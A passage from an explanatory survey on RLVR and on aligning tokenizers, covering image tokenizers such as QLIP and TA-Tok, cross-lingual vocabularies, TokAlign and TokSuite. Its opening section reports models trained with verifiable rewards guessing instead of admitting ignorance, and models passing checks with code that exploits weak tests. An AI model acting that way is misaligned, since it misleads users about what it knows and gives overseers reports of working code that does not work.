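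Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also make some behaviour worse. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes an "RLVR tax", which includes models admitting ignorance less often, misjudging their own confidence and drifting from their instructions. Models may admit ignorance less often because of the reward function. If it gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Sala suggests giving an honest "don't know" a middling reward and a wrong answer a negative one. That reward is still checkable if the question has a known answer, but someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

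The division between preference and correctness is hard to maintain in practice. Lambert notes that developers can build preference pairs by marking a correct solution as preferred to an incorrect one, so that DPO also trains for correctness. Conversely, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rubric-based rewards, which extend reinforcement learning to tasks without verifiable answers by having a language model do the grading. The evaluations also overlap, since KTO's largest gain over DPO was on arithmetic and CTPD reports results only on ability benchmarks. In Lambert's view, RLHF began as a way to align models with human preferences and has become a way to make them effective.

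Behavioural alignment includes making outputs pass a correctness check, so RLVR counts as behavioural alignment whatever it checks. This definition is more useful because it follows from how the methods work and doesn't require guessing at developers' motives. However, a method can meet it without bringing a model closer to what people value. Whether RLVR does so depends on what the verifier tests and what it misses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits RLVR with removing the errors of a learned reward model, but it notes that a model can still find solutions that pass the check without being correct, such as code that exploits weak tests and doesn't work for the user.

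## Building image tokens that match language

Preference training starts with an existing tokenizer. A text tokenizer only has to split up symbols that people have already written, but a photograph contains no such symbols, so an image tokenizer has to learn its own. Engineers building a "text-aligned" tokenizer also try to make those learned symbols correspond to language, and they do most of this work before anyone collects human preferences.

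### From a patch to a token

Many image tokenizers rely on vector quantization, which rounds a vector to the nearest entry in a list. A neural network called the encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, roughly one for each small square patch. The codebook is a table of $K$ further vectors, $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Each patch vector $z$ receives the number of its nearest entry,

$$k(z) = \arg\min_{k}\,\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2,$$

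and that number is the patch's token. A second network, the decoder, looks up the entries and tries to redraw the image from them.

Suppose a codebook has three entries, $c_1=(1,0)$, $c_2=(0,1)$ and $c_3=(-1,0)$, and the encoder turns a patch into $(0.9, 0.3)$. The squared distances from this vector to the entries are 0.10, 1.30 and 3.70, so $c_1$ is nearest and the token is 1. A second patch, encoded as $(0.8, -0.1)$, is also nearest to $c_1$ and gets the same token. The decoder receives $(1,0)$ for both patches, so it cannot distinguish them.

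The encoder, codebook and decoder usually learn together. For an image $x$, its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and a vector $z$ with nearest entry $c$, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}(z) - c\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}(c)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the term as a constant. The first part penalises errors in the redrawn pixels, the second moves the codebook entry towards the vector, and the third keeps the vector near its entry. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training copies the decoder's gradient straight past the rounding step to the encoder.

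Jin, Liu and colleagues compare this technique with ordinary image compression in *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026). Quantization is the main source of loss in formats such as JPEG, which aim to keep pixels accurate. Visual tokens are meant instead to keep what a later model needs to answer questions or produce pictures. Some systems skip quantization and pass on continuous vectors, which are also called tokens.

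The loss above does not involve words. In *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens*, Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) tested how much the tokens of five such tokenizers behave like words. Almost every token in a vocabulary appeared within the first 100 images, whereas new words keep appearing in text at a slowing rate. The tokens mostly stood for parts of objects. Chan and colleagues also mapped each visual and human language by which of its tokens occur together. The visual maps matched the human ones less well than the human ones matched one another. So "visual word" is a loose name for a codebook number, and a closer match to language takes extra training.

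### Contrastive training

The usual way to supply that match is contrastive training on pictures with captions. One encoder turns the picture into a vector $v$ and another turns the text into a vector $w$, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is the dot product $v^\top w$, which is 1 when they point the same way. Training then sets a multiple-choice test, in which the true caption $w_1$ has to stand out from the captions of other pictures:

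$$p = \frac{\exp(v^\top w_1/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v^\top w_j/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability $p$. Suppose the true caption has similarity 0.8, a single false one has 0.2, and the temperature is 0.5. The two exponentials are $e^{1.6}\approx 4.95$ and $e^{0.4}\approx 1.49$, so $p$ is about 0.77 and the loss is about 0.26. At a temperature of 0.1, the same similarities would give a $p$ of about 0.998 and almost no loss, so the model would learn little from this pair.

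The model is also trained to do the reverse, choosing the right picture for each caption. Training works best when there are many wrong answers to choose from, so batches are large. *QLIP* gives typical sizes of 32,000 to 98,000 pairs. The best-known model of this type is CLIP, which learned from about 400 million pairs. Several later tokenizers use it as a source of knowledge about what pictures show.

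"Alignment" has an exact definition in this part of the field. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, define it as the expected distance between the vectors of a matching pair, such as two crops of one photograph. With $f$ as the encoder, and with the distance squared as is usual,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\, \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{-2\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}.$$

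The first average is over matching pairs, and the second is over pairs drawn independently from all the data. The same measure also applies to a picture and its caption. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2v^\top w$, so in the example the squared distance from the picture is 0.4 for the true caption and 1.6 for the false one.

An encoder could make the alignment loss zero by sending every input to the same point, but its vectors would then carry no information. The uniformity loss discourages this collapse because it is highest when all the vectors coincide and falls as they spread out over the sphere. Contrastive training includes a similar pressure. In a collapsed system both captions have similarity 1, the probability is one half, and the loss is 0.69 instead of 0.26. Wang and Isola proved that as the number of non-matching examples grows without limit, the contrastive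 loss separates into a term that rewards alignment and a term that rewards uniformity. In their experiments, giving alignment too much weight caused the encoder to send all inputs to one vector. An alignment score therefore means little without a measure of spread.

### Frozen word codebooks

Two systems from 2023 connected images to language more directly by using words as the codebook. *Language Quantized AutoEncoders* (Liu, Yan and Abbeel, 2023) replaced the learned codebook with the word embeddings of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. Its system, LQAE, assigns each of an image's 256 vectors to the nearest word or word piece. It then hides about half of these tokens, the frozen RoBERTa fills them in, and a decoder reconstructs the image from RoBERTa's output. LQAE trains only the image encoder and decoder, using images without captions.

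The tokens are real words, but they don't describe the picture. One encoding includes the run "Banana Sons Lowe Suc 153 Research Lennon". Liu and colleagues point out that the method could encode a picture of a dog as words about rivers, because it only requires similar images to have similar strings.

No person could read these strings, but they had some structure that GPT-3.5 could use. After five labelled examples of each class, it named the class of a new image correctly 69.8% of the time with two classes and 36.5% with five. Guessing among the names would give 50% and 20%. When Liu and colleagues arbitrarily assigned an ordinary image tokenizer's tokens to RoBERTa's words, accuracy fell to between 0 and 3%.

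*SPAE* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) kept the frozen word codebook but trained the encoder to choose words that fit the picture. CLIP scores how well each word in the vocabulary matches the picture, and a "semantic loss" pulls the encoder's vectors towards the embeddings of high-scoring words. A picture of an espresso machine produces tokens such as "presso", "Thermo" and "stove", as well as the Dutch "koffie", although CLIP's vocabulary is English.

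They also tested the two ingredients separately, by giving a frozen language model one example of each of five classes:

| Tokenizer, with 256 tokens per image | Classification accuracy | Reconstruction error (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned codebook | 19.6% | 5.48 |
| Frozen word codebook | 19.5% | 7.44 |
| Frozen word codebook with semantic loss | 46.2% | 5.17 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's representations of two sets of images, and a lower score is better. Swapping in a vocabulary of words did not improve accuracy, which stayed at chance. The gain came from the loss that tied particular words to particular pictures. Sharing a language model's vocabulary is therefore little evidence that an image tokenizer's tokens match the words' meanings.

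The full SPAE system arranges tokens in a pyramid, from a single token at the top to a grid of 256 at the bottom. Classification was best, at 65.1%, with the top 21 tokens, and fell to 46.3% with 341. Reconstruction needed the lower layers, and SPAE beat the 256-token learned codebook only when it used all 597 tokens, reaching an FID of 4.41. *QLIP* takes the need for so many tokens as a sign that a frozen word codebook may not be the best choice. But in the table above, the frozen codebook with the semantic loss did slightly better than the learned one with the same number of tokens, so the pyramid may be more responsible for the high token count than the word codebook is.

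### QLIP: matching a whole caption

QLIP (2025) rounds each patch vector by keeping only the sign of each of 28 numbers. This gives 28 bits, or about 268 million possible tokens, without a word codebook or any other stored table. Contrastive training matches the tokens to language.

In the first stage, the visual encoder, text encoder, quantizer and decoder train together on a billion images with accompanying text. They share a loss that adds up pixel errors, a quantization term and the contrastive loss. In the second stage, the engineers remove the text encoder, freeze the visual encoder, and tune the quantizer and decoder to produce sharper pictures. They split training into two stages because contrastive training needs huge batches, and the losses that sharpen pictures use too much memory to allow batches that large.

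Training matches the text to a single vector that summarises the whole image, so no loss trains an individual patch token to resemble a particular word. A caption such as "a burger sitting on a table" affects the patch tokens only because they come from the same encoder as the summary vector.

The relative weight of the two aims matters a lot. The table gives results after the first stage. Accuracy is how often comparing an image's summary vector with the text vectors of 1,000 class names picks the right name.

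| Text matching : reconstruction | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 75.7% | 367.8 |
| 1 : 1 | 75.1% | 162.6 |
| 1 : 100 | 74.7% | 41.7 |
| 1 : 1,000 | 74.3% | 35.3 |
| 1 : 10,000 | 35.4% | 35.6 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.1% | 35.7 |

At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, the system reconstructs images as well as one trained only to reconstruct, but it loses 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The second stage lowers the FID to 3.21, compared with 3.81 for a similar tokenizer trained without text, although that tokenizer did slightly better on a stricter measure of pixel error. *QLIP* argues from these results that matching language and reconstructing images need not conflict.

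That is true of the encoder, but the accuracy figures come from the summary vector, which never passes through the quantizer. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers connected different layers of QLIP to a language model that answers questions about pictures. On GQA, a test of this task, the model scored 61.2 with vectors from the second-to-last layer, 50.7 with vectors from the last layer before rounding, and 40.4 with vectors after rounding. An encoder trained without any text scored 50.8 from its second-to-last layer. The tokens did not preserve most of the benefit of text matching for answering questions.

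The tokens worked better for generating images from text. With the same generator and 15 million images, QLIP's tokens scored 78.2 on DPG-Bench, which checks whether an image contains what a long prompt describes, while tokens from the tokenizer trained without text scored 34.0. Text matching apparently made the tokens easier to predict from a description, even though it left them a poor basis for answering questions.

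### TA-Tok: a codebook made from word vectors

TA-Tok returns to the word codebook but lets training adjust it. It stacks 65,536 token embeddings from the language model Qwen2.5 into a matrix $E$ and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ to get the codebook, $C = EW$. Training changes $W$, the image encoder and a small decoder, while $E$ stays frozen. Because all the entries share $W$, training can stretch and rotate the codebook to suit images but cannot move one entry without affecting others.

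The decoder has to reproduce features of the picture rather than its pixels. These features are computed by SigLIP2, a frozen vision model trained earlier on images and text. TA-Tok was trained on 200 million images with their captions removed, so it gets information about language only indirectly, from Qwen2.5's embeddings and from SigLIP2. Nothing in its loss rewards giving a photograph of a dog the codebook entry that came from the word "dog". SPAE's semantic loss did reward this kind of match. With TA-Tok, the language model has to learn it later, when it trains on pictures and text together.

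The language model's vocabulary then grows by 65,536 image tokens, whose starting embeddings are the rows of $C$. Changing only these embeddings and keeping the same tokenizer gives a fairly clean test of whether the link to words helps. In *Vision as a Dialect*, starting from the codebook gave average scores of 92.9 on questions about images and 70.6 on producing them, a small gain over the 91.1 and 69.6 from random starting embeddings. A second test compared the whole codebook with a conventional one and showed larger gains in understanding, but the conventional codebook had half as many entries and much shorter vectors, so the link to words may not explain all of the improvement.

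The finished 7-billion-parameter model, Tar, performed about as well as Janus-Pro-7B, a leading model of the time that uses continuous vectors to interpret images. Tar matched Janus-Pro on a test of whether named objects appear in a picture, scored lower on the broader MMBench (74.4 to 79.2), and scored higher on GenEval, a test of generated pictures (0.84 to 0.80). Rounding to discrete tokens therefore hurts performance less than the QLIP experiment might suggest, at least when the language model trains on the tokens at length.

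*Vision as a Dialect* acknowledges that TA-Tok loses some information, especially for reading text within pictures, and reconstructs images less well than traditional tokenizers. TA-Tok can represent an image in 729, 169 or 81 tokens. Using 81 tokens instead of 729 lowered the average score on questions about images from 92.9 to 86.6, but with limited training data the shorter sequences were better for producing images.

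Tar uses a separate generative model to turn tokens back into a picture, and this model fills in plausible detail. Its FID of 2.60 on a standard set of images measures how realistic the outputs look as a group, not how accurately each one matches its original. A generator that gave every street sign crisp, invented lettering could still score well.

### AlignTok: alignment without text

Engineers working on image generation also speak of aligning a tokenizer when there is no text to match and there are no discrete tokens. Diffusion models, which produce pictures by gradually removing noise, usually work on a compressed grid of continuous numbers called latents, and the network that computes the latents is also called a tokenizer. In *AlignTok*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025) built one from DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images.

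Chen and colleagues first froze DINOv2 and trained an adapter, which compresses DINOv2's 1,024 numbers per position into 32, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image. Next they trained all the parts together so the latents would hold finer detail. Reconstruction improved quickly, but the latents lost most of their information about what the picture showed. To stop this, they added a penalty on the squared distance between each new latent and the one the frozen first-stage system produces for the same image. Finally, they froze everything except the decoder and refined it.

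Increasing the penalty's weight preserves more meaning in the latents but loses image detail. Without the penalty, a simple classifier identified the object's category from the latents 9.5% of the time, and reconstruction FID was 0.33. A weight of 1 gave 35.1% and 0.36, and a weight of 10 gave 40.9% and 0.59. The diffusion model produced its best pictures with a weight of 1. Here "alignment" means keeping a network close to an earlier version of itself while it learns a new task. The reference model plays a similar role in preference training.

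Chen and colleagues also trained one text-to-image model on AlignTok's latents and another on those of FLUX VAE, a widely used tokenizer. AlignTok was worse at reconstruction, with an FID of 0.44 against 0.10, but the model trained on its latents generated pictures that scored higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer (0.56 against 0.16). Better representations can thus improve a measure of preference without training on preferences.

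| System | What training changes | What stays frozen | What image vectors have to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQAE | Image encoder and decoder | RoBERTa and its word embeddings | The nearest word embedding, whatever it means |
| SPAE | Image encoder and decoder | Word embeddings and CLIP | Embeddings of words that CLIP finds fitting |
| QLIP | Everything at first, then the quantizer and decoder | The visual encoder in the second stage | A caption's vector, for the image as a whole |
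| TA-Tok | Image encoder, projection $W$ and small decoder | Qwen2.5's word embeddings and the SigLIP2 teacher | SigLIP2's features, by way of projected word embeddings |
| AlignTok | Adapter and decoder, then all parts, then the decoder | DINOv2 in the first stage, all but the decoder in the third | The latents from its own first stage |

### What later training cannot recover

Rounding limits everything that comes after it. Let $T(x)$ be the tokens of an image $x$, and let $q$ be a question about it. A policy with parameters $\theta$ that receives only the question and the tokens gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid q, T(x))$. If two images have the same tokens, $T(x_1)=T(x_2)$, then

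$$\pi_\theta(y \mid q, T(x_1)) = \pi_\theta(y \mid q, T(x_2)) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and every } \theta.$$

The two sides are equal because they are the same function applied to the same input. This holds for every value of $\theta$, so post-training, which changes $\theta$, cannot make the policy treat the two images differently, whatever the preferences, reward or amount of data. The policy's answers may vary by chance between attempts, but not in a way that depends on which image it received.

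Suppose photographs of two equally common medicine labels, one reading "5 mg" and the other "50 mg", produce identical tokens. If the policy answers "5 mg" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ on the first and at most $1-p$ on the second, so its average accuracy can't exceed 50%. If 80% of such labels read "5 mg", always answering "5 mg" would be right 80% of the time but wrong for every patient on the higher dose.

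Preference data runs into the same wall. Labellers who can read the labels prefer "5 mg" for the first photograph and "50 mg" for the second, but the policy receives these as opposite verdicts on the same prompt. With $m$ as the DPO margin in favour of "5 mg", the average loss over the two pairs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big] \;\ge\; \log 2 \approx 0.693,$$

and it reaches that minimum only at $m=0$, which is where training began. More labels of this kind would only confirm the tie.

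Many different images must share the same tokens, because there are far more possible images than token sequences. In the version of QLIP with 16-by-16-pixel patches, each patch holds 6,144 bits of colour information and its token holds 28. There are therefore $2^{6144N}$ possible images of $N$ patches, but at most $2^{28N}$ token sequences. TA-Tok reduces a 384-by-384 image from about 3.5 million bits to at most 11,664. This doesn't show that any of these collisions matter, since most possible images are meaningless noise and many others differ only in ways that nobody could notice. Experiments are needed to find out whether a tokenizer merges images that people need to tell apart, and TA-Tok's acknowledged weakness at reading text in pictures suggests that some do.

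The proof also assumes that the policy has no other source of information. A caption that mentions the dose would let the policy tell the two images apart, and so might a close-up of the label, which would have its own tokens. Some systems give the language model continuous vectors from before the rounding step, as in QLIP's best results on questions about pictures. Engineers can also retrain the tokenizer. Without one of these changes, the policy can't recover the distinction that the tokenizer removed. A policy can also receive different tokens for two images and still fail to use the difference, but further training may well fix that.

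Image generation has a related limit. A policy that generates image tokens can learn which sequences people like, but the decoder determines any detail the tokens don't specify. If people dislike how the decoder draws fingers, and the tokens don't describe fingers precisely enough to fix this, the decoder needs training.

Ordinary text tokenizers are lossless, as *QLIP* notes, so the original string can be rebuilt exactly from the tokens. Two different prompts therefore never have the same token sequence, and the proof doesn't apply. A language model may have difficulty counting the letters in a word that is a single token, but the token's number still determines the spelling, so the model can learn to do it through training. The limit does apply if a tokenizer alters text before splitting it. Some older tokenizers convert everything to lowercase, which would make the two answers about the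 ocean in the previous section identical wherever they differ only in capitals. No amount of preference data could then teach the model to favour the lowercase version.

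## Matching vocabularies across languages and models

A text tokenizer can preserve every character without recording that two words mean the same thing. In most multilingual models, "eat" in English and "ci" in Hausa have unrelated token numbers and separate embeddings, so the model has to learn from its training text that they are equivalent. Researchers have tried to build such correspondences into the vocabulary. They have also matched the vocabularies of two models so that one can adopt the other's tokenizer. Both are very literal forms of representational alignment because they link symbols to symbols, and neither involves preferences or values.

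### One number for words with the same meaning

Al Kautsar and Koto (2025), in *Parallel Tokenizers*, gave words and their translations the same token number. They trained an English tokenizer on Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. About 66% of these were words, such as "drink" and "administration". Most of the rest were fragments such as "-ing", which have no reliable translation. They used Google Translate to translate the words into 13 languages with little training data, including Hausa, Javanese and Amharic, and gave each translation the number of its English original. If "eat" were number 4,000, "ci" would also be number 4,000 in the Hausa vocabulary. They then trained an ordinary tokenizer on each language's Wikipedia and filled the remaining places with its tokens.

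On average, this matched 82% of the word tokens and 61% of all tokens. PanLex, a bilingual dictionary, had matched only 21.5%. Fluent speakers checked 100 words in each of three languages and judged 83% of the translations correct overall, ranging from 76% in Minangkabau to 89% in Sundanese.

Leaving aside a term that marks text segments, the vector that enters the model for each token is a sum:

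$$e = E_k + P_{\text{position}} + L_{\text{language}}.$$

$E_k$ is row $k$ of an embedding table that all the languages share, so whatever the model learns about row 4,000 from Hausa text also applies to Javanese. $P$ marks the token's position and $L$ marks the language. The language vector is necessary because a row in the unmatched 39% can stand for unrelated pieces of text in different languages, and because a sentence of matched words and its word-for-word translation could otherwise be identical inputs.

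The scheme also separates words that have the same spelling but different meanings. "Burro" means "donkey" in Spanish and "butter" in Italian. An ordinary multilingual tokenizer may give both words the same number, whereas parallel tokenizers would give them different ones.

To test the idea, Al Kautsar and Koto trained two models from scratch on the same text, one with a single tokenizer for all 13 languages and one with parallel tokenizers. Both were encoders, which represent text but don't generate it. The parallel tokenizers used 1.57 tokens per word, compared with 1.89 for the single tokenizer. The parallel model's representations also agreed better across languages. In a test of matching sentences to their translations by comparing vectors, its error rate was still high at 74.1%, but lower than the single-tokenizer model's 83.6%, and it did better on 66 of the 78 language pairs.

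The table shows how well the models classified text after fine-tuning, either with labelled examples in every language or with none in the language being tested. The scores are F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

| Test | All languages: single | All languages: parallel | None in tested language: single | None in tested language: parallel |
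|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (NusaX) | 76.1 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Hate speech (AfriHate) | 69.6 | 69.8 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Emotion (EthioEmo) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| Emotion (BRIGHTER) | 48.3 | 49.7 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The average gain was 0.9 points when there were examples in every language, and only the two emotion tests showed a statistically significant difference. The average rose to about 2.1 points when there were no examples in the tested language, as expected if shared numbers help carry knowledge from one language to another.

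Parallel tokenizers no longer improved classification when Al Kautsar and Koto started from mBERT, an existing multilingual model, and continued its training with each kind of tokenizer. Both versions averaged about 64 on the four tests, although the parallel one was still better at finding translations. Closer agreement between representations did not improve classification in this case. Parallel tokenizers also have difficulty with languages that lack their own vocabulary, because the model must borrow another language's. With the full set of fine-tuning examples, the single tokenizer did better on five such languages.

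It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the shared numbers, because the parallel model had language vectors and shorter token sequences and trained at twice the learning rate. Al Kautsar and Koto left a test of the language vectors to future work. A useful control would shuffle the numbers, so that "eat" and "ci" no longer matched, and keep everything else the same.

### Giving a trained model a new vocabulary

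Developers sometimes want to replace the tokenizer of a finished model, for example because it splits some languages into too many pieces. Llama 3's tokenizer produces 3.95 times as many tokens for Armenian text as for English text of the same size in bytes. But a new tokenizer splits text into different pieces and numbers them differently, so the model's existing embeddings no longer match the tokens.

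Li, Zhang and Zong (2025), in *TokAlign*, choose starting embeddings for the new tokens by looking at the company each token keeps. They run both tokenizers on the same mixture of multilingual text, computer code and mathematics, using about a billion tokens. An algorithm called GloVe then gives every token a vector of 300 numbers, based on how often it occurs near each of the others. A token that appears in both vocabularies keeps its old embedding. Every other new token is paired with the old token whose GloVe vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own,

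$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and starts with a copy of that token's embedding.

In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, the new vocabulary contains "swiftly", which the old one lacks. The vector for "swiftly" is $(0.8, 0.6)$.

| Old token | Vector | Cosine similarity to "swiftly" |
|---|---|---|
| quickly | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.96 |
| slowly | $(1, 0)$ | 0.80 |
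| Tuesday | $(-0.6, 0.8)$ | 0 |

"Swiftly" therefore starts with the embedding of "quickly". "Slowly" comes a fairly close second despite its opposite meaning, because it occurs in similar sentences.

Two sets of vectors trained separately may not use the same directions for the same things, so cosines between them could be misleading. Li and colleagues tried a variant that describes each token by its similarity to 300 tokens found in both vocabularies, and got slightly better results.

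The mapping can't be one-to-one when the new vocabulary is larger than the old one, though Li and colleagues describe it that way. Google's Gemma has 256,000 tokens, while Pythia, the family of open models they modified, has about 50,000. Many new tokens must start as copies of the same old token, and further training has to separate them. The first half of that training changes only the embeddings and the output layer, and the second half changes the rest of the model as well.

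Learning the vectors and pairing the tokens took less than two hours on a server with 128 processor cores. The training then ran for 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and took roughly 100 GPU-hours for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. ZeTT, a rival method that trains an extra network to produce the embeddings, took 419 GPU-hours.

After these 5,000 steps, the models recovered 98.0% of their original performance on average, across several model sizes and four new vocabularies. The lowest figure was 94.5%, for a switch to Llama 2's smaller vocabulary, and switches to Llama 3's averaged 99.1%. These percentages overstate the recovery, because a model can score well above zero on multiple-choice tests by guessing. Switching the 1-billion-parameter Pythia to Gemma's vocabulary with TokAlign lowered its average score without worked examples from 49.6 to 48.4. With random embeddings for the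 new tokens, it still scored 35.6, which would count as 72% recovery. TokAlign recovered about 92% of the difference between random embeddings and the original model, while ZeTT, with a score of 45.5, recovered about 71%.

Switching to the tokenizer of Qwen2, a Chinese model, shortened text in 13 languages by 29% on average. Li and colleagues measured prediction with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Immediately after the switch, the small Pythia's perplexity was about 120 with TokAlign and 340 with ZeTT. After 2,000 steps of multilingual training, its perplexity with TokAlign fell to 6.9, better than the original model's 8.2. But the original had no extra multilingual training, so some of that improvement may not be due to the tokenizer.

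Li and colleagues examined nine new tokens from three languages and usually found no clear relationship in meaning with the old tokens TokAlign had matched them to. They suggest that fragments of words may have little meaning to match. The pairs are still informative, because shuffling them raised the initial loss and slowed training. TokAlign is better understood as matching tokens by how they are used than by what they mean.

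A shared vocabulary also lets one model learn from another's probabilities token by token. CTPD, the preference-transfer method described earlier, keeps both tokenizers and compares spans of characters, whereas TokAlign replaces one of them. After adopting Qwen2's vocabulary, the small Pythia scored 54.0 when it learned from the probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, compared with 49.9 when it learned only from Qwen2's written answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks, with no teacher, reached 53.1, so most of the advantage over written answers doesn't depend on a teacher.

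### Using translations to decide where words split

Both methods match tokens after a tokenizer has split the words. In *Conditional Unigram Tokenization with Parallel Data*, Vico and Libovický (2025) tried to choose the splits so that tokens in one language would correspond to tokens in another.

They started from the Unigram tokenizer, which gives every possible piece of text a probability and chooses the split with the highest product. Their version makes each probability depend on a translation. Suppose $S$ is the translated sentence, already split into tokens $s$ by a fixed tokenizer. The probability of a piece $t$ is

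$$p(t\mid S) \approx \frac{\sum_{s\in S} c(t,s)}{\sum_{t'}\sum_{s\in S} c(t',s)},$$

where $c(t,s)$ counts how often $t$ and $s$ occur in matching text, and $t'$ runs over all pieces in the vocabulary.

For example, the German word "unglücklich" might appear opposite the English tokens "un" and "happy". If the formula gives "un" a probability of 0.20 and "glücklich" 0.15, the split scores 0.03. If the whole word has a probability of 0.02, the tokenizer splits it. The numbers are invented, but an English token boundary can encourage a similar one in German in this way. To save memory, Vico and Libovický first used an automatic word aligner to pair words, so their tokenizer depends on alignment in the oldest sense of the term.

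They tested four language pairs in both directions, with vocabularies of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The new tokenizer did not improve translation overall. It beat an ordinary Unigram tokenizer in only four of 24 comparisons, all with the largest vocabulary. Some of the losses were large. From Czech to Ukrainian with a 16,000-token vocabulary, it scored 35.3 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation, while the Unigram tokenizer scored 46.1.

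The correspondence between tokens was not clearly better either. With small vocabularies, the method left fewer source tokens unmatched. From Czech to Ukrainian, for example, the unmatched share fell from 23% to 13%. But the ordinary tokenizer generally produced more one-to-one links, which were closer to the method's goal.

The new tokenizer helped small language models predict text in a single language. For Ukrainian with 8,000 tokens, perplexity per byte was 1.009 instead of 1.014, and most other comparisons also favoured the new method. Cross-lingual matching probably does not explain this. The best result, 1.006 for Italian, came from a tokenizer that had failed and split everything into single characters, which can hardly correspond to French words. Shorter tokens give a model more steps of computation per sentence, which may account for part of the gain.

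Vico and Libovický blame a shortage of data. An ordinary Unigram tokenizer with 32,000 tokens needs 32,000 probabilities, but a table of all pairs between two such vocabularies has about a billion cells. They estimate that their method would need about 4 million sentence pairs to match the ordinary tokenizer on one-to-one links, and 28 million to match it on tokens per word. They had 60,000 pairs for German and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. The languages that most need help from a larger neighbouring language are therefore the least likely to have enough data for this method.

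### How much the tokenizer alone changes

Comparing two commercial models reveals little about the effect of their tokenizers, because the models also differ in size and training data. For *TokSuite* (2026), Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues trained 14 models with the same architecture and text sources but gave each a different existing tokenizer. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

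The random starting values were also the same where possible. Altıntaş and colleagues merged the 14 vocabularies into one "super vocabulary" that gives each distinct string one number and one starting embedding. The merge matches tokens by spelling, so the two meanings of "burro" would start from the same vector.

The models answered easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of Japan, and then answered altered versions with typing errors, missing accents, emoji or decorative lettering. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week caused six of the 14 models to get it wrong. The main measure is the relative drop in accuracy,

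$$\frac{\text{accuracy on clean questions} - \text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on clean questions}}.$$

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Accuracy on clean questions | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

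Changing only the tokenizer moved accuracy on clean questions by up to 12 percentage points. Vocabulary size didn't predict how well a model coped with altered text. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost the least accuracy on such text, even though TokenMonster's vocabulary came only from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that splitting the same word consistently helps. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster treats them alike.

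TokenMonster's advantage is smaller than it looks, because its model began with the lowest accuracy. A relative drop of 0.17 from 0.76 leaves about 0.63, and a relative drop of 0.27 from Tekken's 0.85 leaves about 0.62. This calculation is rough, since the averages weight the questions differently, but it suggests that the best and worst tokenizers in the ranking gave similar accuracy on altered text. The other 12 tokenizers had drops of 0.22 to 0.26. Training the Llama 3.2 version from three different random starts gave drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

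For particular changes, some tokenizers differed much more. Decorative lettering caused a drop of 0.11 with XGLM's tokenizer and at least 0.51 with every other. XGLM's tokenizer converts styled characters to plain ones before splitting the text, which also turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2. The model handles decorative lettering well because it receives only plain characters, but the tokens don't preserve whether a 2 was an exponent.

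Because the models were trained on equal numbers of tokens, those with longer tokens were trained on more text, from 100 gigabytes with ByT5 to 477 with XGLM. To control for this, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on identical text, and the average drops stayed between 0.23 and 0.25. Model size made a modest difference. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the drop was 0.26 at 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 0.22 at 7 billion.

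Tokenizer design affects this kind of robustness, but training can make up for much of a tokenizer's weakness. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design is the main influence, but their own tests of commercially developed models make that hard to accept in full. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on about 2 trillion tokens, had an average drop of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer. That gap is almost as large as the one between the best and worst tokenizers in the controlled experiment.

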